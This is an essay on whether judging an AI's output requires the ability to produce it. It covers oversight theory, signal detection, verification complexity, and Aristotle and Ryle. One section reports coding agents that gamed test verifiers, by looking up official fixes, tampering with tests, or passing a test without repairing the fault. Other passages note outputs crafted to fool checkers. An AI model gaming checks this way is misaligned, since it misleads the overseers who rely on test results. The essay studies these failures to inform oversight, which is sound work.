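# Whether judging an AI's output requires the ability to produce it oneself

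## What does an overseer have to be able to do?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. In a familiar form, the system drafts some code, a diagnosis or a plan, and a person approves the draft or sends it back. That person is the overseer, who judges the AI's output, can reject it and is meant to answer for it.

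Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people should now contribute specification, verification and oversight rather than volume of work, though they add that labour-market data barely show such a shift so far. Anyone who hires or trains people for this new role has to know which skills it requires. An organisation that hands its coding to AI must go on training coders if only people who can write good code can recognise bad code, but it could train reviewers directly if recognising bad code is a separate skill.

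### One approval, four abilities

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers in one database table and their orders in another. Some customers have registered twice, so the shop asks an AI system to write code that removes the duplicates. The AI writes thirty lines that keep each customer's newest record and delete the older ones, and an engineer must approve the code before it runs on the live database. But years ago the shop set up its database so that deleting a customer record also deletes every order attached to it, and most orders are attached to the older records. The code will run without an error message and erase several years of sales records.

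Finding a fault in a piece of code is a different task from writing the code. Suppose an AI writes a database change that deletes a duplicate record without first moving its orders to the surviving record. An engineer who couldn't write the change herself might still find the fault by running it on a copy of the database and comparing the number of orders before and after. Conversely, a colleague who always gets such changes right out of habit might skim the AI's version and not notice the missing step.

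Explaining the fault means naming the deletion rule as the cause. The order count shows that something is wrong, but not what caused it. People can also reject a bad change for a bad reason, such as disliking its layout. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models, not people, reviewed restaurant recommendations with planted errors. A rejection counted as a "right-reason hit" only if the recommendation was faulty and the reviewer named the requirement it violated. Of the models' correct rejections, 98% met that standard. But the customer review that exposed each error was always on screen, so the result is weak evidence about faults that a reviewer has to search for.

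An overseer may also have to take over, which means doing the task oneself when the AI fails or its output is rejected. The AI's second and third attempts at a database change might be no better than its first. Or someone might have approved the first one, the orders have vanished, and a person has to restore a backup while customers are still buying. That person needs to be able to write database changes and to understand the database's current state. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and error detection, in which a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. They rank error detection as the more demanding way for oversight to be effective. The order may well be reversed for the overseer's own skill at the task, because takeover requires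 someone who can do the work and error detection might not.

The four abilities can be divided among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight within an organisation where an operator monitors single outputs and a domain expert reviews borderline cases. The shop could likewise employ a reviewer who only finds faults and keep a database specialist on call. Somebody must be able to take over, but that alone doesn't show that the person who judges the work must be able to do it.

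### Two skills and three senses of "able to produce it"

*Generative skill* is the ability to produce acceptable work of a given kind, and *evaluative skill* is the ability to tell such work from faulty work of the same kind. In the shop, writing the change takes generative skill and finding its fault takes evaluative skill. Explaining the fault doesn't fit neatly under either, because someone who can say that the deletion rule also deletes the orders is already close to knowing what the AI should have written. This is one reason to suspect that the two skills overlap.

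Whether judging an output requires the ability to produce it also depends on what that ability means. On the narrowest reading, the overseer must be able to produce the same output or one as good. This strict requirement would prevent her from approving anything better than her own best work, so AI could save her time but could not expand the range of work she can take responsibility for.

On a looser reading, she only needs to be able to do work of this kind. She can write ordinary database changes competently, even if she could not have written this one. This is probably what most people mean when they say that a code reviewer should be a coder, although much depends on how broadly one defines "this kind".

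An overseer can also be counted as able to produce an output if they could do so in the past. An engineer may have written database changes for ten years, then moved into management and not written one since. Whether she still judges them well depends on how much the ability to judge fades without practice.

Evidence for one reading does not carry over to the others. An experiment that has people attempt a problem and then mark someone else's answer to it provides evidence about the ability to produce that particular output. Comparisons of experienced programmers with beginners are about the ability to do that kind of work, and they usually do not separate present ability from years of past practice.

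### The tracing condition

The shop could give the approval button to someone with neither skill. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an account of what would be wrong with that. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons. Many scholars and policy-makers had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" does not amount to control, because the person there may lack the information or the options to influence what happens, or may misjudge what the system can do.

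Their account has two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The second is the *tracing condition*: the system's behaviour must lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. More exactly, that person must understand, or be in a position to understand,

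- what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

The idea comes from how we assign responsibility in cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be too impaired at the moment of the crash to count as responsible for it, but we trace her responsibility back to her earlier choice to drink, knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning from one person's earlier and later actions to many people and a machine.

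They also describe how it fails. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody satisfies the condition. The shop could easily end up in the same position. The AI's developers may know that it tends to overlook deletion rules but not feel answerable for the shop's data, while the engineer answers for the data but cannot see that anything is wrong.

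This is why a person who cannot recognise a bad output seems unable to meet the condition. If faulty and sound changes look alike to her, she does not understand what a change will do when she approves it, and she is in no position to stop a faulty one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is for more than finding someone to blame afterwards, and that it requires people along the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes.

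The word "seems" is needed because understanding a system differs from understanding each thing it produces. An engineer who knows that one in five of the AI's changes is faulty, and so runs every change on a copy first, may understand the AI's capabilities well enough. She might also be responsible, as the drunk driver is, if she agreed to approve changes knowing that she could not judge them. But that would only establish who is to blame, not restore the lost orders.

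Skill is not sufficient either. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to see when to intervene and the control to do it. Even a very skilled reviewer can't keep bad output from being used if the organization ignores their rejections. Legal duties of oversight, such as those in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, are a separate question.

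The tracing condition concerns understanding and doesn't mention being able to produce the work. It therefore fairly directly supports requiring overseers to be able to evaluate the work, but it supports requiring them to be able to produce it only if evaluation depends on that ability.

### Measuring how well someone judges

Psychologists have long been able to measure this kind of judgement with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

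Suppose the engineer reviews 100 database changes, of which 20 are faulty. She flags 12 of the faulty ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Her *hit rate*, the share of faulty outputs that she flags, is 12/20, or 60%. Her *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that she flags, is 8/80, or 10%.

The theory assumes that each change leaves her with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Faulty changes leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap. She flags a change when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from faulty changes and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula:

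d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For the engineer, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell faulty from sound. A separate number, c, gives the position of her criterion and is minus half the sum of the two z-values. Her c is about 0.5, and a positive value means that she leans towards approving.

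Counting correct decisions instead barely separates the engineer from a reviewer who approves everything unread. She made 84 correct decisions out of 100, flagging 12 faulty changes and passing 72 sound ones. The reviewer who approves everything makes 80, because 80 of the changes are sound. The problem is clearer with other invented reviewers of the same 100 changes.

| Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged (of 20) | Sound changes flagged (of 80) | Correct decisions | d′ |
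|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 12 | 8 | 84% | 1.5 |
| A more suspicious engineer | 17 | 24 | 73% | 1.6 |
| Someone who flags one in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 74% | 0 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined |

The suspicious engineer separates good changes from bad about as well as her colleague and catches 17 of the 20 faults, yet she makes fewer correct decisions overall than a person who reads nothing. Whether her suspicion is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless second look, which d′ is designed not to measure.

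The last entry in the table is undefined because no z-value exists for a rate of exactly 0 or 1. Wixted describes a standard fix, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. Here, that would give the person who approves everything a d′ of about 0.5, but only because there are fewer faulty changes than sound ones, so the score is not evidence of skill. Wixted also warns against tests that contain only one kind of item, since someone who flags everything would get full marks on a test made up entirely of faulty changes.

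The difference between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes rather than their sensitivity. A manager who mistook the falling hit rate for a loss of ability would choose the wrong remedy. Chen and colleagues found that the criterion moved in the other direction among their language models. When the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks the AI claimed to have made, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the hit rate across all the models stayed above 99%.

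Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the reviewer's criterion only if the impressions from faulty and sound items are both normally distributed with the same spread. They also note that yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether this holds, so reviewers have to give graded ratings to test it. In its basic form, d′ also gives a misspelt comment the same weight as the loss of several years of orders, and it does not measure whether the reviewer could explain the fault or take over.

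### Four rival answers

The strictest answer is that overseers must be able to produce the kind of output they judge. Someone who could not write an acceptable database change would then always have a low d′ for database changes, because noticing a missing step requires knowing which steps belong there. A fairly small number of people who judge well but produce badly would refute this claim. A correlation between the two skills could exist without one requiring the other, since general ability or familiarity with databases could raise both.

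A weaker version of the claim is that people need generative skill only to *learn* to judge. They learn what goes wrong by making mistakes themselves, and may keep that sense after they stop doing the work. The engineer turned manager would still make a good overseer, but a newcomer who had only studied examples of good and bad changes would not. A firm that gave all its beginners' work to AI might not notice that it had stopped training new reviewers until its current ones retired.

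Or evaluative skill may be independent, meaning that people can acquire and use it without ever having been able to do the work. The two skills could still occur together in most people. This answer depends on whether training in judgement alone can raise d′ to a useful level in people who still cannot produce anything acceptable.

Finally, the right aids might replace both skills. An automatic test could count the orders before and after every change. The AI could supply a certificate, meaning extra evidence that makes its answer easy to check, or a second AI could argue against the first. A person with neither skill might then reach the right verdict, although the d′ would measure the person and the aid together, and someone would still have to realise that the test should count orders. Such aids help much less with takeover. When a change fails the test and the AI can't produce a better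 one, the shop needs someone who can write it.

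## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

People who think overseers can judge output they couldn't produce themselves often point out that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need, makes part of this idea precise.

### P, NP and factoring

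Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one of them, 89, divides it exactly. Confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method by which it could recover them from their product in any practical amount of time.

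P and NP are classes of problems with yes-or-no answers. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the number 89 is a certificate for answering "yes" to "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Everything in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. If P differs from NP, at least one problem in NP has no polynomial-time solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

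A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Factoring might still be in P, even if other problems in NP are not. The conjecture also concerns the hardest inputs as input size grows without limit, so it has no bearing on whether a particular thirty lines of code are easier to check than to write.

A problem being in NP also guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If the question is whether some code ever fails, an input that makes it fail is a certificate, and anyone can check it by running the code. There may be no short certificate showing that the code works on every input. Someone who approves code is relying on the claim that it works, which is harder to certify than the claim that it fails.

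The advantage of checking doesn't depend on the conjecture either. Computers can multiply matrices in polynomial time, and checking the product still takes fewer steps than computing it.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, one takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose an AI has to multiply these two, where each inner bracket is a row:

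A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]

It gives the product as C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]], but the last entry should be 3×0 + 4×2 = 8, not 9. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to catch such errors without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random vector r (a list of zeros and ones) and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is the product of A and B, the two always agree.

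With r = (1, 1):

- Br = (2 + 0, 1 + 2) = (2, 3)
- A(Br) = (1×2 + 2×3, 3×2 + 4×3) = (8, 18)
- Cr = (4 + 4, 10 + 9) = (8, 19)

Since 18 is not 19, C is wrong. But with r = (1, 0), Br is (2, 1), and A(Br) and Cr both equal (4, 10). The check misses the error because it is in the second column, which is multiplied by zero. Of the four possible vectors, only (1, 1) and (0, 1) expose the error.

Each round of the check misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, whatever the product's size. If a row contains a wrong entry, the check misses the mistake in that row only if the row's errors, each multiplied by the matching entry of r, add up to zero. With the rest of r fixed, changing the entry that matches the wrong number from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the size of the error, so at most one of the two equally likely choices can make it zero. The probability that 20 independent rounds all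 miss a wrong product is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product passes every time.

Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns in the schoolbook way takes a billion multiplications. A round of Freivalds' check takes about three million, so even 20 rounds need only about 60 million. (For the tiny matrices above, the check saves nothing.)

The mismatch between 18 and 19 shows that something in the bottom row is wrong, but not which entry or what it should be. The check is also unreliable if whoever produced the answer can predict r. An AI that knew the checker would always use (1, 1) could submit [[4, 4], [9, 9]], which passes although both bottom entries are wrong.

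### Certificates and interactive proofs

Freivalds' checker receives only the answer. Checking can become easier still if the program that produced the answer must also supply evidence for it. *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of a mathematics program that answered 2 when asked for the smallest x equal to both 1 and 2. Mehlhorn proposes that a program return a certificate with its answer, which should prove the answer "even to a dummy" and which a much simpler program checks.

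One of his examples is the problem of colouring the points of a network black and white so that no two connected points share a colour. This is like seating guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they have quarrelled with. If such a seating plan exists, it is the certificate, and the host only has to go down the list of quarrels and check that each pair is apart. If none exists, there is always a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, two neighbours would end up at the same table.

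The host can check either certificate without knowing how to search for it. But if she doesn't understand why an odd ring rules out every seating plan, she is taking that certificate on trust.

In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions instead of reading a finished certificate. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So he can test her claim about a difference he can't see, although he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

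The same idea works for calculations far too long for the checker to do. Suppose an AI claims to know the total of a formula, built from additions and multiplications, over every on-or-off setting of forty switches, which is a sum of about a trillion terms. The checker asks for a short formula that gives the total for any value of the first switch, with the other 39 already summed over. She checks that its values for "off" (0) and "on" (1) add up to the claimed total. Then she sets the first switch to a random number, say 5,318, which leaves the AI with a claim about 39 switches, and she repeats the procedure for the next switch. After forty rounds no sum remains, and she can check the AI's last claim by working out the original formula once for the numbers she picked.

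If the claimed total was false, the AI had to give a false short formula in the first round. Two different short formulas agree at only a few values, so a random number chosen from a large enough range will almost certainly leave the AI with another false claim to defend. The same happens in each later round until the last, when the checker can test the remaining claim directly. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a polynomial-time checker can use this kind of questioning to verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They believe this class extends well beyond NP.

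All these methods require an exact statement of the problem. The host knows who has quarrelled with whom, and the checker has the formula, but the online shop has no formula for whether a change does what the shop wants.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people conclude far too much from P and NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson is only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He calls this a less impressive claim.

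Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, offers a counterexample from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program halts. For example, a program that is easy to write in a few lines could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

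Several readers thought the comparison was unfair because the writer can choose one convenient program, while the checker must handle any program. They added that the writer isn't asked to prove that the program halts, and that with such a proof, checking might be easy again. Wentworth replied that checking is hard in practice because the checker must handle anything. In his view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because the verifier must rule out every possible attack.

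Wentworth's everyday examples are closer to an overseer's work. In one, from the discussion under his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an app's owner pays a contractor to build part of it. The contractor sends back a large chunk of code, and the owner has to find out whether it does what he wants and has no security holes. Some software can prove such things, but the owner must first write down what he wants in a formal language. Wentworth thinks this usually takes as much work as writing the code, if the owner understands what he wants well enough to do it at all.

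In the post itself, he considers the keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't know to look for these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to be in the same position as these buyers.

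Wentworth offers hardly any evidence for this, and he concedes that testing it would take deep research into many products. One reader reported the opposite experience, saying that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features he had not appreciated. Still, the example shows a difficulty unrelated to computing power, since a buyer could examine a refrigerator all day and never measure what is wrong with it.

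### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Wentworth's first post that most people's confidence in checking comes from ordinary life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators, he added, often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

He also denied that a judge has to be able to decide every case. Someone who is asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a judge who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

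Wentworth replied that this fails against an adversary, who will look for outputs that fool the judge rather than leave her unsure. The problem can also arise without an adversary. The thirty lines that remove duplicate customers are easy to read, so an engineer who has forgotten the deletion rule has no reason to ask for a clearer version.

Christiano responded that someone else can then point out the mistake. A defender may need weeks to find a security hole because the attacker can hide it anywhere, but confirming it is usually quick once someone correctly says where it is. Christiano expects AI systems to point out many of these mistakes. Another commenter objected that confirming faults, however many, never gives us reason to believe that none are left, and Christiano did not answer this.

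Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how good the checking has to be. Wentworth wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching faults. Whether that is enough depends largely on the harm a missed fault would do. A fair chance of detection may deter fraud, since investigators can punish it afterwards, but it doesn't bring back several years of lost sales records. In the discussion of his later post, Wentworth argued that for the most dangerous AI systems, a single property could be enough to block delegation if people's survival depended on it and they could not verify it.

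Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that remains hard to recognise even after someone has explained it. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth said that the lack of known examples proves little, because people would not notice the ones that fooled them. Christiano answered that in software, anyone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. Researchers could also look for faults that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, which would at least make the dispute measurable.

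Wentworth has shown that checking work isn't always easier than producing it, and that the hard part is often knowing what to check. Christiano's point still holds, because a judge who can reject unclear work doesn't need a method that decides every case. But his policy deliberately raises the judge's false-alarm rate, since she will reject sound work that she can't follow, and some valuable work may have no clear version. It also doesn't catch faulty work that looks clear, unless somebody points out the fault. Neither of them settles the empirical question of how often that happens.

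A reader of the later post noticed that it conflates the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. The reader saw no reason to care about a refrigerator's hidden flaws unless building a better one from scratch would be less trouble than finding them. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to delegate. It is not enough for an overseer who has to answer for the result, because knowing that a change would have been harder to write than to check does not help her find its fault.

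### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei accepts that the balance varies from task to task, and he draws a prediction from it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he proposes that the more easily people can verify solutions to a task, the more easily they can train AI to do it. Training works by producing many attempts and rewarding the good ones, which requires some way of telling which are good. Wei lists five conditions that make this practical:

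- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many can be checked at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks quality;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond simply passing or failing.

He expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets all five within a few years.

Some of his examples are easier to check than to produce, such as crosswords, or a website like Instagram, which took teams of engineers years to build. Others take about the same effort either way. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing code may take as long as writing one's own. Some tasks are harder to check than to produce. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it did. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find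 out whether it was good for people.

"Law" is too strong a word for what Wei's evidence shows. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but he says himself that benchmarks rarely become popular unless their answers are easy to check. Much of the record therefore leaves out tasks that are hard to check. His website example also shows that the difficulty of checking depends on what is being checked. He thinks any layperson can see whether the site works properly, but a layperson can see only whether things like the photographs load, not whether the site stores its passwords safely.

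He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. An answer key makes a mathematics competition quick to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise, though someone has to do the work of writing the key or the tests.

### Verifiers for coding agents

Developers train and test coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code on their own, with automatic verifiers, usually sets of tests that a change has to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for these agents, reliably verifying a complex solution has become harder than producing one, a reversal of the old intuition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the ability to verify what agents did often limits their training.

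The reversal is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the answers that have become easy to produce are plausible but not necessarily correct. Even if making a guess takes less work than reliably judging it, finding a correct answer may still take more work than confirming it.

The Qwen Team's main point is that a verifier checks a stand-in for what people want. They accept a set of tests only if the original faulty program fails it and the repaired program passes. Yet some tests that met this standard had little to do with the instructions, and others required a typo from the original repair, so a correct solution without the typo would fail. The team built an AI judge to find such tasks, but it was better at judging whether instructions were clear than whether the tests matched them.

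Agents also learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by finding the official repair online or tampering with the tests. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, an agent passed 28.57% of tasks this way and solved 40.22% cleanly. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored how the agent worked, the first figure fell to 0.56% and the second rose to 60.53%. So better verification helps a great deal, but the team expects stronger agents to find new loopholes.

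*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) analyses a faulty repair that passed a genuine test. Programs often hold text back for a moment before displaying it, and a "flush" command forces it out at once. In Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, one such command had no effect. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. An AI model changed the program so that every write caused a flush, but the command itself still had no effect. The change passed this test and the other official tests that Gao had selected.

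Gao then reset the record after the first write, so that only the command could produce a flush, and the repair failed. The repair also crashed with a kind of output that had worked before the change. A different model had repaired the command properly, yet the official test gave both repairs the same result. One patch for one fault doesn't show how common such cases are.

Verifiers also sometimes reject sound work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of one set of coding tasks. Of these, 24 denied credit to sound work and only two let faulty work through. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the AI model.

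Testing a verifier can miss such defects. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote verifiers and then tried them on their own solutions. Sixteen of these verifiers contained requirements that the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agents had tried only solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. More trials of the same sort would not have exposed it, since that required somebody to think of a legitimate solution that did not meet the requirement.

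### The difference between effort and skill

Complexity theory measures difficulty in steps, and Wentworth, Christiano and Wei mostly compare time or effort. For overseers, the question is whether someone who could not do the work, even with unlimited time, could still judge it. The time a check takes may not reflect the skill it requires, since a check that requires a rare skill may be much quicker than one that requires hardly any.

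Factoring shows that an overseer doesn't always have to be able to produce the specific output she approves. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a 600-digit number, even if no one could have found them. But the same person can probably factor smaller numbers, such as 15 or 8,633, so the example leaves open whether an overseer must be able to do that kind of work.

Freivalds' check of a matrix product takes much less work than computing the product, but almost as much skill. The check multiplies matrices by vectors, and the schoolbook method of computing the product does the same thing once for each column of the second matrix. Anyone who can carry out the check could therefore compute the product, given enough time. Verifying the facts in an essay, by contrast, may take longer than writing it did, but a patient person with a good library could do it without being able to write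 a readable page.

| Work to be judged | Is checking less effort than producing? | Could someone check it who can't produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix product, by Freivalds' check | Yes, far less | Hardly, since the check uses the same operation |
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers, by adding again | No | No |
| Seating plan for two tables | Usually | Yes, by going through the list of quarrels |
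| Whether a water bottle leaks | Yes | Yes, by filling it |
| Facts in an essay | Often not | Yes, by looking them up |
| Database change, by counting orders before and after | Yes | Yes, if someone thinks of counting orders |

The two columns of answers vary independently, so showing that a check is quick doesn't show that an unskilled person can do it. A quick check can use a different skill from the one that produced the answer, as when someone tests a bottle by filling it, or it can use the same skill for less time.

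The condition in the table's last entry applies more widely, because each person in the table already has the check, and inventing a check may take more knowledge than applying it. Few people who can multiply a matrix by a vector would have thought of Freivalds' method. The same goes for counting the shop's orders, and computer science does not establish whether a person can learn to think of that check without ever having written a database change.

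## Must a competent critic know how to do the work?

Aristotle considers whether a judge must be able to do the work in *Politics*, where he discusses whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. One objection is that only doctors can judge whether a doctor has treated a patient well, and government may be no different. Aristotle answers that we also accept the judgement of people who have studied medicine without practising it. He adds that in some crafts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. For example, he says the person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, a steersman judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and a diner (in one translation, the host) judges a feast better than the cook.

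### What the user of a house can judge

Each of these products has a purpose, and whoever uses it finds out whether it serves that purpose. The householder knows that the kitchen is dark and that the stairs are too steep for her father. Since the builder was trying to make a house that suited her, she has a better claim than he does to judge whether he succeeded.

A user is much less able to judge faults that don't show. If the builder never fastened the roof to the walls, the house may be pleasant to live in for twenty years, until a storm takes the roof off. A diner can tell that the chicken was delicious, but not that it will make him ill tomorrow. Use eventually exposes such faults through the damage they do, but that is too late for anyone who has to approve the work beforehand.

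None of this refutes Aristotle, because he makes his claim only for some crafts and his subject is elections. The sociologists of science Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) give a modern version of his example in *Expertise revisited II*. They use the term "technical connoisseurship" for the skill with which a householder judges whether her bathroom has been tiled properly. She can see whether the lines are straight, but unless she knows how walls are waterproofed, she won't think to ask what is behind the tiles.

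### Ryle's argument about critics

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle takes nearly the opposite view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He holds that nobody can competently criticise embroidery without knowing how to sew, an essay's style without knowing how to write, or an experiment without knowing how to conduct one. More generally, he says that understanding a skilled performance requires "some degree of competence in performances of that kind".

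Ryle wasn't mainly interested in critics. He was attacking the picture of the mind as a hidden place behind what people do, and the passage is about how anyone understands anyone else. According to *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, it rejects two views that still have defenders: that we interpret other people by applying a theory of how minds work, and that we do it by simulating their thoughts. The claim about critics follows from what he puts in their place. His argument goes roughly like this:

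1. Someone who can't play chess can watch a game and see every move, but she can't tell the clever moves from the stupid ones. Judging a performance therefore takes understanding as well as eyesight.
2. Understanding a move does not consist in inferring the hidden thoughts that caused it, because nobody could ever check such inferences.
3. It consists in applying the standards that make moves good or bad. The player applies the same standards, since she watches for her own mistakes as she plays.
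4. Playing and judging are therefore two uses of a single ability.
5. So anyone who can judge chess has some ability to play it.

The step from shared standards to a single ability is weak, because doing something well also involves thinking of what to do and carrying it out. Ryle grants that the performer originates what the spectator only follows, which allows that someone could have the standards but lack these other abilities. She might, for example, know exactly what an even row of stitches looks like but be unable to sew one.

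Ryle could answer that knowing the standards is already part of knowing how. He says something like this about readers of Plato: a person who can appreciate the force of Plato's arguments knows how to do part of what Plato knew how to do. But if judging embroidery counts as a small part of knowing how to embroider, every competent critic has "some degree of competence" by definition, which leaves open whether an inspector of embroidery has to be able to sew.

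Chess also suits the argument unusually well. A chess player has perhaps thirty or forty legal moves, and moving a piece takes no skill. Someone who could reliably judge every move could therefore play well, if slowly, by judging each one and choosing the best. The ability to play would then come from the ability to judge, which is the reverse of what Ryle's example of the critic is supposed to show. The method fails for prose, because nobody can list all the sentences that might come next.

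### How much competence is "some"?

Ryle doesn't think a critic has to match the person she criticises. He writes that it does not take genius to recognise genius, and that "a good dramatic critic may be indifferent as an actor or playwright". Earlier in the chapter he mentions critics who set out admirable principles of prose style in terrible prose, and he allows that a poor boxer might be a brilliant critic of boxing. So he rejects the strict requirement that an overseer be able to produce an output as good as the one she approves. He also says that a critic may be unable to explain a fault, as when a young sailor can see that a knot is tied wrongly but can't describe how to tie it.

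Ryle's chapter *Knowing How and Knowing That* treats knowing how and understanding as matters of degree. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's tactics, and after long study may completely understand how the champion won a particular match, but will never be as quick or as sure as the champion. An amateur would presumably notice if the champion left her queen undefended, but miss a quiet pawn move that cost her the game thirty moves later. On this view, a little competence makes someone a limited critic, and how much she needs, which Ryle never specifies, depends on how well hidden the faults are.

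A critic who used to do the work may still know how to do it. Ryle treats know-how as a disposition, like the brittleness of a glass that nobody has ever dropped. An embroiderer who hasn't sewn for ten years still knows how to sew, provided she could do it if someone gave her a needle.

Suppose a seamstress develops arthritis and can no longer sew. It would be strange to conclude that she has become a worse judge of stitches, yet if sewing and judging are the same ability, losing one should mean losing the other. Ryle could say that she has lost the means to sew but kept the know-how, as some philosophers say of a pianist who has lost her arms. But then a critic can have all the know-how Ryle asks for without being able to produce anything, so he is no longer requiring generative skill.

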